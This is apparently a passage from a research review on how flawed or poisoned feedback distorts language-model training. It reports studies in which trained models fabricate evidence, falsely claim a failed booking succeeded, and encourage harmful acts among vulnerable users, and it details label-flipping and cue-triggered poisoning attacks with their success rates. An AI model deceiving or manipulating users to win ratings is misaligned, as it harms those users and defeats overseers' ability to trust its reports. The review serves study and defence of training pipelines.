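The time limit matters a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the readers had to rely on the policy's argument and whatever supporting lines they could find. Those conditions may be realistic for rushed annotators, but the results are weak evidence about people with time to check. The programming result is less certain than the reading results because, with ten evaluators, the rise in the error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

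After RLHF, the reading policy fabricated more convincing evidence and stopped switching between the two answers mid-argument. The programming policy wrote more convoluted programs with fewer helper functions. Some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on those written before it (558 seconds against 540), so they had not reduced their effort.

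Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs grew much less than under the imperfect rewards. The problem therefore came mostly from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The reading result is harder to interpret because the policy may have been trained without the passage. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answer options as input, but not the passage, for both the policy and the task-specific reward model. A 5,000-token passage would not have fitted into the 4,096-token window of Llama 2, the model used for training. A policy that cannot read the passage can learn little except how to sound right. However, some of its arguments quote real lines from the text, so it may have seen part of the passage, and the summary may be abbreviated. This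 uncertainty does not affect the programming result.

These models date from 2023, and current ones would get far more of the answers right. Later work supports parts of the argument. Movva and colleagues found biases in the Chatbot Arena votes behind one of the reading rewards, and in Shapira and colleagues' tests, best-of-N selection made some false agreement more common.

Annotators may also be unable to see what a model has done. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round they collected conversations and ratings, then updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from responses individually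 rated good or bad instead of from comparisons between pairs of responses.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error, which the simulated users could not see. These users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error. During training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. The users honestly rated what they saw. A real traveller would eventually discover that there was no ticket, but only after the developer had collected the good rating.

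### Who the annotators are

Williams and colleagues also simulated users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and asked for therapeutic advice. When every user rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned within a few rounds to give it. The researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable in this way and had the rest rate sensibly. Each conversation came with a description hinting that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, if vulnerable, or independent, if not. The assistant learned to encourage the vulnerable users while giving the others ordinary advice. The researchers report the same result when the descriptions did not mark vulnerable users as gullible.

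The user's description was part of the prompt, so the policy could tell the minority from the sensible majority. The covariance formula applies to each prompt separately, so the majority's ratings did not protect the minority. If the assistant had encouraged everyone, it would have lost far more good ratings than it gained. By adapting its advice to the description, it could get good ratings from both groups.

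A policy usually has no information about the paid annotators who will judge its answers, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. Williams and colleagues point out, however, that annotators who talk with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, may reveal something about who they are. Ordinary users reveal much more, especially when the chatbot has access to their past conversations.

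The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulator's instructions, so the experiment cannot show how many real users would reward such advice, but it does show that a small share can be enough. A related real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o whose training had included users' ratings.

Ordinary differences between groups of annotators have produced much smaller changes. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

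The researchers divided the labels by gender, politics and ethnicity. They used DPO to train seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's labels, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. They did not train separate models for Americans and Germans, and country had no significant effect on any of the five ratings.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models | Effect of training on everyone's labels |
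|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | toxicity | −0.035 | −0.242 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | emotional awareness | +0.049 | +0.083 |
| White minus Black participants | emotional awareness | +0.046 | +0.083 |

Ali and colleagues describe these differences as percentage points, so 0.035 means 3.5 points. The gender difference is about a seventh of the effect of training on everyone's labels. The political and ethnic differences look similar in size, but each is more than half of the corresponding training effect.

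The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher among conservatives than liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than White ones. These differences could explain the direction of the results, because the policy may change less when it is trained on ratings from annotators who already find most answers emotionally aware.

GPT-4o-mini's scores do not show which group's labels produced the better model. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but its ratings of emotional awareness may still be closer to one group's than another's. Having each group rate both models would show whether people prefer the model trained on their own group's labels.

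The statistics also overstate how certain the differences are. All seven base models learned from the same sets of labels, so their agreement shows that the effect carries over between models, but not that a new sample of annotators would produce it. Only 138 participants were Black, and they supplied about 690 ratings of each quality. Training on two random samples from the same group would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

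Group averages also predict individuals' ratings poorly. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that, on five datasets with American annotators, fine-tuned models could not reproduce people's ratings from demographic traits alone. The models learned mainly from examples of each person's own ratings.

The way Ali and colleagues combined conflicting ratings affected toxicity more than the annotators' gender did. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229 and majority voting by 0.158. Training only on unanimous ratings, which discards the 85.3% of answers that annotators disagreed about, reduced it by only 0.039. Like majority voting, averaging gives at most one label per answer, so its better result suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information.

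### Which answers annotators compare

Annotators usually compare answers from the model in training, so patterns in its answers can distort the labels. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers also had an irrelevant feature, the word "AI". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. The good answers were accurate, safe and mentioned AI in nearly every sentence, while the bad ones told the user to do something harmful and did not mention AI. The model learned to produce both kinds about equally often when a prompt contained "can you".

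GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Twenty people repeated the labelling, each choosing the best and worst answers to 50 prompts. Their figures were 36.05% and 1.31%, so the pattern was not specific to the AI judge.

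When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the version without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so the annotators were not rewarding the word itself. But a preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice, and the reward model trained on these labels learned to favor the word. In similar matched pairs, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time.

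Training then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100% with both PPO and DPO. With best-of-N selection, the share rose from 20% for a single draw to 60% for the best of 16. Only about a fifth of prompts in the source dataset contained "can you", so PPO and DPO must have also led the model to mention AI in answers to prompts without the phrase.

The PPO figure comes from extremely strong optimisation. The penalty coefficient was 0.001, so *s* was 1,000, compared with 10 for DPO, which aims at the same best policy. When *s* is 1,000, the formula predicts that the policy will almost completely adopt anything the reward model clearly favours.

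In the most informative control, Hahm and colleagues trained another model whose answers were about equally good with and without the word "AI". Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 5.74% of that model's preference pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 9.21%. Best-of-N selection no longer made the word more common, which is strong evidence that its correlation with quality caused the earlier increase.

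An intermediate version made the answers with "AI" only slightly better, but the share still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% with the best of 16. The labels were almost as one-sided as before, at 22.56% against 0.66%. Pairing the best of four answers with the worst probably contributed, because it turns a small average advantage into a nearly unanimous label.

The phrase "can you" was unnecessary. In a version that mixed good and bad answers on every prompt, the share of selected answers containing "AI" rose from 45.4% with one draw to 97.2% with the best of 16. The share was 65.0% with two draws and 81.6% with four, compared with the 70% and 91% expected if every answer with "AI" had outscored every answer without it.

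A better reward model might not have helped. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, and in matched pairs each usually scored the version without "AI" higher. Best-of-N selection still made the word more common, because the policy produced few good answers without it.

They also trained two ordinary models with reward models that had learned from the distorted labels. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Both increases are far smaller than the rise to 100%. If the test used 500 prompts, as the main experiment did, the smaller increase could be due to chance.

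The researchers repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other features, including praise for Tesla, claims that women are superior to men and arguments against switching the model off, and all nine became more common. The researchers did not report PPO or DPO runs for these features, so the features may not take over completely as the word "AI" did.

### Could the correlation arise naturally?

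Despite the name "alignment tampering", the model doesn't have to intend to influence its own training. The researchers built in the correlation, and they say it is an open question whether one would emerge in ordinary training.

Answer quality probably has weaker correlations with features such as length and a confident tone. Hahm and colleagues also cite evidence that reward models trained to favour truthful answers can show political bias. But a normal base policy's good answers would differ from one another in many ways, unlike those of a policy that gives dangerous instructions in half its answers and mentions one particular topic in the rest. That variety should make it easier for a reward model to separate quality from any one feature.

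A small share of affected data may be enough. When the researchers mixed distorted pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data, a 5% share made the word about as common under best-of-N selection as in the original experiment. But in every distorted pair, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, whereas a natural correlation would also produce some pairs in which only the rejected answer did.

A developer could look for natural cases by sampling many answers to each prompt from an ordinary base policy and measuring which irrelevant features appear more often in the better ones. The developer could then train one policy on those answers and another on pairs matched for quality. If a feature became more common only in the first policy's answers, its correlation with quality would be the likely cause.

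### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues added conventional safety data to each round of training. Harmful behaviour remained common even when this data made up 75% of the total. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. Filtering often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful answers, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

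Standard tests missed much of the damage. Training on vulnerable users' ratings often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy advice much safer. Asking the assistant to write out its reasoning rarely helped, because the reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

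In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a classifier applied to the RLHF-trained model's internal activity did little better than chance at picking out incorrect programs. A similar classifier had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it on cue. Finding a fault that researchers planted is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find one that emerged in training.

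When the remedies for alignment tampering removed the unwanted word, they also lowered quality. Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models designed to ignore misleading features. They report each policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Reward model | How it works | Highest share mentioning "AI" under PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | averages the weights of several reward models | 100% | above 90% |
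| InfoRM | discards information that does not help predict the labels | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | adds comparisons with answers to other prompts | 67% | 70% |

Collecting new labels as the policy changed did not solve the problem either. In each of five rounds, the researchers collected labels on answers from the best policy so far and retrained the reward model. By the fifth round, the word "AI" spread much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly. Most of the new answers contained the word, so both answers did in 64.52% of all pairs, and a reward model cannot learn from such pairs whether the word is good or bad.

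The data lacked good answers without the word. A developer who had identified the feature could write some, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to separate style from quality, but identifying the feature is harder. Hahm and colleagues proposed a detector that checks whether a policy's answers to one prompt fall into two distinct clusters with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the model they had built and only 2 for an ordinary model. But 56% of the flagged prompts did not contain "can you", so the detector is better at warning that a model has a problem than at finding the affected prompts.

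### Differences between the designs

| Study | Source of the training labels | Assessment of the result | Size of trained models | Origin of the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | people for reading, a rule for programming | 45 people, checked against known answers | 7 billion | limits of human checking, imitated by a rule for programming |
| Williams and colleagues | simulated users | GPT-4o-mini and the simulation | 8 billion, with checks up to 27 billion | built into the simulated users |
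| Hahm and colleagues | GPT-4.1, with a survey of 20 people | word counts and GPT-4.1 | 3 to 8 billion | built into the base policy |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 14 billion | existing differences between groups |

The largest changes came from distortions that researchers built in and could make as strong as they liked. The rise from 19% to 100% shows how much training can amplify a strong correlation, but it doesn't estimate the effect in an ordinary training run. The group differences of 3.5 to 4.9 points came from real annotators, though they depend on one set of prompts and an AI judge. Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence that trained models mislead people, because their evaluators were real people and the correct answers were known.

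All the trained models are small by current standards, and it is hard to say how the results would change with size. A more capable policy makes fewer mistakes, so training rewards it less often for hiding them. But it may also be better at predicting what a particular user wants to hear, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

A more realistic experiment would train successive versions of a large model on real users' ratings and have independent people assess its advice. Williams and colleagues decided against using real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of deploying a potentially manipulative model. A company that already trains on user ratings could study the question with less additional risk. Before and after each round of training, it could compare the advice its model gives to simulated users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem.

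## Training experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

People can also falsify labels on purpose. How much this changes the trained model depends largely on which part of the data they control.

### Who could corrupt the data

- An annotator can give a false label, but cannot change the prompt or the answers.
- A contributor to a public dataset can add pairs, and so chooses the text as well as the label.
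- The operator of a training platform can read and alter the whole dataset, and the training code too.
- A user can write any prompt and rate the answer, but the text of the answer comes from the model.

Experiments on malicious annotators often assume more access than a single annotator has. In these experiments, the attacker changes only labels but chooses which ones after seeing the whole dataset. A labelling company, or someone who broke into its systems, could do that, but a single worker sees only the pairs assigned to them. If 200 people shared the work equally, ten of them would have to reverse every label they gave to flip 5% of the total, and they could not pick the most useful pairs from everyone else's share.

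### Flipped labels

The attack researchers have repeated most makes answers longer, which raises the developer's computing costs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced it as RankPoison in *RLHFPoison*. After they flipped selected labels, the trained models wrote longer answers without scoring worse on safety. In a second version, answers grew longer only when the question contained a particular word.

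Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, reran RankPoison on three models trained with DPO, flipping 5% of the labels. They then looked for a smaller set of flips that would have the same effect. The table gives the average increase in answer length compared with a model trained on the original labels.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF, 5% flipped | PKU-SafeRLHF, smaller set | HH-RLHF, 5% flipped | HH-RLHF, smaller set |
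|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% (13% fewer flips) | 55% | 27% (30% fewer) |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% (11% fewer) | 108% | 87% (30% fewer) |
| Llama 2 13B | 25% | 37% (8% fewer) | 163% | 127% (20% fewer) |

The largest figures are imprecise. The 163% increase has a standard error of 55 percentage points. Kusaka and colleagues averaged the percentage increases across prompts, so a few very short answers that became long could account for much of the 163%.

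Large effects from 5% of labels are consistent with the theory of one-sided errors. If longer answers would otherwise win half of all pairs, flipping 5% of the labels in their favour raises their share of wins to 55%. The DPO setting in this experiment corresponds to *s* = 10, so the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a longer answer by (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4.

The smaller sets exist because different sets of flipped labels can produce the same reward model. Kusaka and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of *n* features of an answer. When a developer fits the weights, the labels affect them only through *n* totals, one per feature. If there are many more labels than features, many sets of flips give the same totals, and some of those sets are smaller than others. The researchers derive upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest set and prove that adding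 features to a reward model never reduces the number of flips an attacker needs.

The proofs assume that the attacker sees every label, knows the features, and can set the share of annotators favouring each answer to any value. They also assume that the features stay fixed and that training reaches the exact optimum. In the experiments, the features changed during training, so the guarantee no longer applied, and the reduction in flipped labels was modest. The reduction was largest on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, but the attack was also weaker there, by about half for Phi-3.5-mini. A fair test would compare the attack with RankPoison limited to the same number of flips. Even the smallest successful attack on HH-RLHF changed about 5,600 labels.

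Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who wants DPO to produce a particular policy from a fixed dataset. Their policies are log-linear, which means that the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of known features, apart from a constant for each prompt. For such policies, flipping a label shifts the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) by an amount that stays the same throughout training. This gives a simple lower bound:

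number of flips ≥ pull of the original training objective away from the target policy / largest possible shift from one flip

Some targets are unreachable because the attacker can only reverse existing comparisons. Deciding whether a target is reachable is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A contributor who adds pairs has more freedom, but Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that steering a whole policy this way takes a number of pairs proportional to the dataset's size.

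### Altered pairs in public datasets

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker control over the text as well as the labels. They trained 21 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with DPO in eight scenarios. In four scenarios, they altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that the preferred answers mentioned a brand or a political subject. In the other four, they swapped the labels on 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by an AI model, to make the trained model less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions. In all eight, every altered prompt contained a cue, a short phrase meant to activate the behaviour later.

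When the prompt contained the cue, the altered data raised mentions of the chosen subject by an average of 82 percentage points in Qwen1.5 14B but by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5 9B. Without the cue, most models stayed within 2 points of a model trained on clean data. In the other scenarios, helpfulness on cued prompts fell by 21 to 58 points on the paper's scale, while honesty fell by no more than 12.

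The effect of model size varied by model family. As size increased, the average rise in mentions grew from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion in Qwen2.5, but fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion in Llama 2. The subject mattered as much as size. The same procedure raised Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla by 6 points and of Trump by 86, so results from one scenario don't reliably show how vulnerable a model is.

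Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly linearly with the share. For Tesla, each additional percentage point multiplied that frequency by about 2.6 in Phi-2 and 4.7 in Qwen1.5 14B.

They conclude that even a minimal amount of altered data can substantially change a model's behaviour, but by their equations for Tesla, altering 0.1% of the data makes mentions of the company only 10% to 17% more frequent, from less than one answer in a thousand. The equations are also a rough fit. With 3% of the data altered, they predict that Qwen1.5 14B will mention Tesla in about 6% of answers, whereas the main experiment found a rise of 65 percentage points.

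An attacker could plausibly have the assumed access when developers combine public datasets, since, as Fu and colleagues note, a model's owner usually lacks a full record of where the preference data came from. Supplying enough corrupted data is harder. Three per cent of HH-RLHF is about 4,800 pairs, which an attacker could supply by publishing a dataset that others adopt, but probably not by adding a few entries to an established one.

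### Corrupted platforms and what overall scores miss

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), a developer uploads honest labels meant to reduce hate speech, and the training platform secretly flips labels on that topic. A reward model based on GPT-2 small was 66.7% accurate with honest labels, 66.0% when the platform flipped half of the labels on the topic, and 63.4% when it flipped all of them. With another small model, DistilBERT, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1%. Entezami and Naseh report that the altered reward models steered policies towards undesirable behaviour on the topic.

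An overall score can hide such a change because it averages over everything else. Suppose a topic accounts for 2% of a test set and accuracy on it falls from 70% to 30%. Overall accuracy drops by 0.8 points. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 1 point, so the developer would not notice. A separate test of the topic would reveal the change, but the developer has to know which topic to test. If the change depends on a cue, even a test on the right topic will miss it when the prompts lack that cue.

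An operator with this much control could also alter the finished model directly, but flipping labels is less conspicuous because the result looks like the product of poor data. Many developers use open-source libraries, where an attacker would have to get the change into the public code or persuade people to install a modified copy. A developer who suspects a platform can retrain the reward model with other software and compare the two models' scores.

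Corrupting a reward model does not always corrupt the policy. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. If an answer has a base probability of one in a million, a run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once, however highly the reward model scores it. The KL penalty also limits how far the policy can move, and the corrupted scores may be for prompts that reinforcement learning does not use. The 1,000 reversed labels that transformed Movva and colleagues' reward model might therefore have had a much smaller effect on a policy.

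DPO does not have this protection. It trains directly on the text of the pairs, so a contributor can raise the probability of text that the policy would almost never have written. This may partly explain the large effects in PoisonBench.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether user ratings can change what a model states as fact. Their simulated attacker had only a user's access. They trained Zephyr 7B with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback.

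Two tests measured the effect. In one, the model chose between a correct option and the attacker's option, and in the other, it answered an open question.

| Attacker's aim | Chose the attacker's option | Produced it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| False claim that a fictional animal exists | 65%, up from 5% | no effect at this scale |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | no effect at this scale |
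| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The 53% for code is close to chance, as is the 51% that a simpler version of the attack achieved for the fictional animal. These results show that the model lost its preference for the correct option, but they don't show that it adopted the false one.

On open questions about facts, the model kept giving its original answers even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier to change because the model already knew both ways of writing it. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in any of these cases.

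DPO gave weaker results than Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. The DPO-trained model chose the false claim about the animal 11% of the time and produced it in 5% of open answers.

The researchers also simulated an attacker with better access by placing false statements directly in the training data, as a contributor could. The model then chose the falsehood 97% of the time and stated it in 93% of open answers. The attacker's share was again 10%, so most of the difference comes from control over the text.

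Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of false ratings matters more than their share of the feedback. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. One person could submit 200 ratings, but not 10% of a large service's feedback.

This seems to conflict with the theory, in which the number of corrupted pairs needed to steer a whole policy grows with the dataset. A likely explanation is that ordinary feedback contains almost nothing about a fictional animal or a particular false headline, so adding more of it does not counteract the false ratings. In Yang and colleagues' bound, honest comparisons unrelated to the target behaviour do not counteract it. General properties such as answer length are different, because almost every honest comparison affects them. PoisonBench cannot show whether the number or the share of corrupted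 pairs matters, because it varied the share within one dataset, which changes both together.

The experiment also assumes that a developer trains directly on the rated answers. In the method described in *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 uses people's reactions to summarise what they seem to want, and a model then writes new preferred answers that follow the summary, with extra precautions against harmful preferences. The text that an attacker rated would not become the preferred answer, but a false preference could still influence the new answer. The GPT-4o case confirmed that OpenAI has used ratings in training, but outsiders do not know how large developers filter them. Hillel and colleagues tested only open models and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

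### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Fu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to test some variants of DPO that are meant to cope with label errors. The average damage was 30.0 points with ordinary DPO, 28.6 with rDPO, which corrects for labels flipped at random, and 22.7 with IPO, which limits overfitting. The poor result for rDPO is unsurprising because an attacker does not flip labels at random. The attacker had not adapted the data to any of these methods, so IPO's advantage might shrink against an attacker who knew the developer was using it.

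Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat some labels as outliers. Their method, R3M, adds a correction *d* to the Bradley-Terry model for each comparison:

P(label) = σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer + d)

A penalty on the size of the corrections keeps most of them at zero. When a label strongly contradicts the scores, R3M raises that label's correction, *d*, instead of changing the scores to fit the label.

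In ordinary training, a label's influence on the reward model's scores is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to that label, so a label assigned a probability of 5% has an influence of 0.95. R3M caps each label's influence at the penalty coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, that label has no more influence than one assigned a probability of 50%.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants, the squared error of the learned rewards is at most about

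(number of corrupted labels + number of prompt–answer combinations) / number of comparisons

The proof assumes a finite set of prompts and answers, bounded rewards and bounded corrections. It allows for deliberate corruption, but the error is guaranteed to vanish only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If an attacker always controls 3% of the labels, the first part of the bound stays at 0.03 however much data the developer collects.

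The R3M experiments used artificial noise rather than manipulation by an attacker. R3M outperformed standard RLHF on simulated robot tasks under three kinds of label noise. On dialogue and summarisation with Llama 2 7B, with Claude 3 as the judge, the DPO version of R3M beat ordinary DPO on both the original data and data with randomly flipped labels.

A focused attack could get past R3M, which protects against outliers, meaning labels that conflict with the pattern of the rest. If the attacker supplies all the comparisons about a fictional animal, those labels agree with one another, and the reward model will learn them as the pattern.

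### Several labels per pair and tracing contributors

Collecting several labels for each pair reduces the effect of one annotator's lies. If honest annotators are right 83% of the time, as in the earlier example, a majority of three is wrong on 8% of pairs. If one of the three is a liar, the majority is wrong on 31%, compared with 100% when the liar is the only annotator. Majority voting protects least on difficult pairs, where honest annotators already disagree, and three labels per pair triple the labeling cost. It doesn't protect against a platform operator, who can alter all three labels, and it is hard to apply to user ratings, since normally only one person sees each conversation.

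Developers can also record who supplied each label. They could then limit how many ratings each account contributes, or remove one contributor's data, retrain the reward model and see what changes. These measures would work best against a single account, because someone with hundreds of accounts could keep each one below any limit. Developers who download a merged public dataset may also have no contributor records.

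*Users as Annotators* (2025) uses each user's pattern of choices to estimate how attentive they are, so that a developer can give careless users less weight. The method is not designed for malicious users, who may be very attentive. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method accounts for manipulators who know the rules, though only in theory.

### A defence for any set of flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence in which the developer assumes that an attacker has flipped at most *K* labels and removes the *K* pairs whose labels could shift training the most if flipped, without trying to identify which labels are false. The size of the shift depends on how much the two answers differ, not on which one the label favours, so the attacker cannot influence the selection by flipping labels. A softer version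 keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

The guarantee limits how far the gradient can move from that of ordinary DPO on clean data. It covers every set of up to *K* flips, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the defence. However, the bound that a developer can calculate is no tighter than the bound without any defence. Without a defence, the worst shift is at most the combined effect of the *K* most influential pairs, divided by the size of the dataset. The defence's bound adds two more terms to that amount, because removing honest pairs also shifts training. Calculating a tighter version requires the clean labels.

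The evidence that the defence helps is experimental. Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs, flipped 30% of the labels, and measured the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the defence removes, the defence reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against the more realistic targeted attack from their earlier paper, combining the defence with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

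Both attacks were fixed in advance, so the experiments do not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. At lower rates, the loss of honest data could outweigh the damage the defence prevents. The developer must also choose *K* without knowing how many labels are false. If *K* is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the defence discards or discounts more honest data than necessary.

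## Experiments with AI judges as annotators

Defences against false labels depend on most of the labels being sound. When a developer uses an AI judge, one model supplies every label, so a bias in that model affects the whole dataset. Researchers have measured such biases in many judges, but far fewer have trained a policy on the labels and examined what it learned.

### Position

To test for position bias, researchers show the judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. A judge that considers only the content picks the same answer both times. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that GPT-4 tended to pick the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

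Later judges vary widely. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare pairs of answers of about equal quality, written by other models. They designated one answer in each pair and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. Either answer could be the designated one, so a judge that never changes its choice would be expected to pick it in both orders about 50% of the time, and a judge that chooses at random about 25%.

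LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42%, so they probably kept their choice on about 85% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 10.5% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.7%. These scores are far below a coin toss, which suggests that these two models usually picked by position, though unusable replies would also lower the scores. Order matters most when two answers are equally good, so the models would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs.

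### Length

The cleanest way to test for verbosity bias is to lengthen an answer without adding content. Saito and colleagues describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2023), who padded lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model rated the padded list above the original more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

Because few real answers are padded so crudely, Saito and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's labels with human choices on conversations from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 usually agreed when people had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. On their measure, which is 0 when agreement does not depend on length, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. People in this dataset also tended to favour longer answers, but GPT-4's preference for them was stronger.

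Errors in the human labels could explain part of the gap. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and people pick the better answer 75% of the time. A judge that is always right would then agree with 82% of people's choices of longer answers and 67% of their choices of shorter ones.

Changing the criteria in the judge's prompt can also reverse its preference. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B at first preferred the more complete of two answers to a technical question, but picked the minimal one after the criteria were changed. A judge's length bias under one rubric may therefore be a poor predictor of its bias under another.

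### Self-preference

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by subtraction:

self-preference = how often the judge prefers its own answers − how often independent judges prefer them

The independent standard was the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which matched human choices on 74 of 100 test items. The table shows results for four judges whose answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B.

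| Judge | Judge prefers its own answers | Independent judges prefer them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |

These figures support the argument that much self-preference is justified. QwQ chose its own answers 93% of the time, and nearly all of that preference was justified by the independent standard. Qwen2.5 72B undervalued its own answers.

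Chen and colleagues found much larger differences in small models, up to 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, and concluded that larger models are less biased. But the measure also rises when a judge cannot tell good answers from bad. If a small model's answers deserved to beat Llama's 8% of the time and the model picked winners at random, it would choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 42 points without favouring itself.

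Part of the preference seems to be for a familiar style. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

Yang and colleagues instead compared only answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. The researchers then took the rate at which a judge chose its own answer in both orders and subtracted the rate for designated answers by other models.

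Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most (+31 points), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most (−23). Greater capability did not prevent self-preference, as DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +23 points and an earlier V3 model of the same size scored +2.

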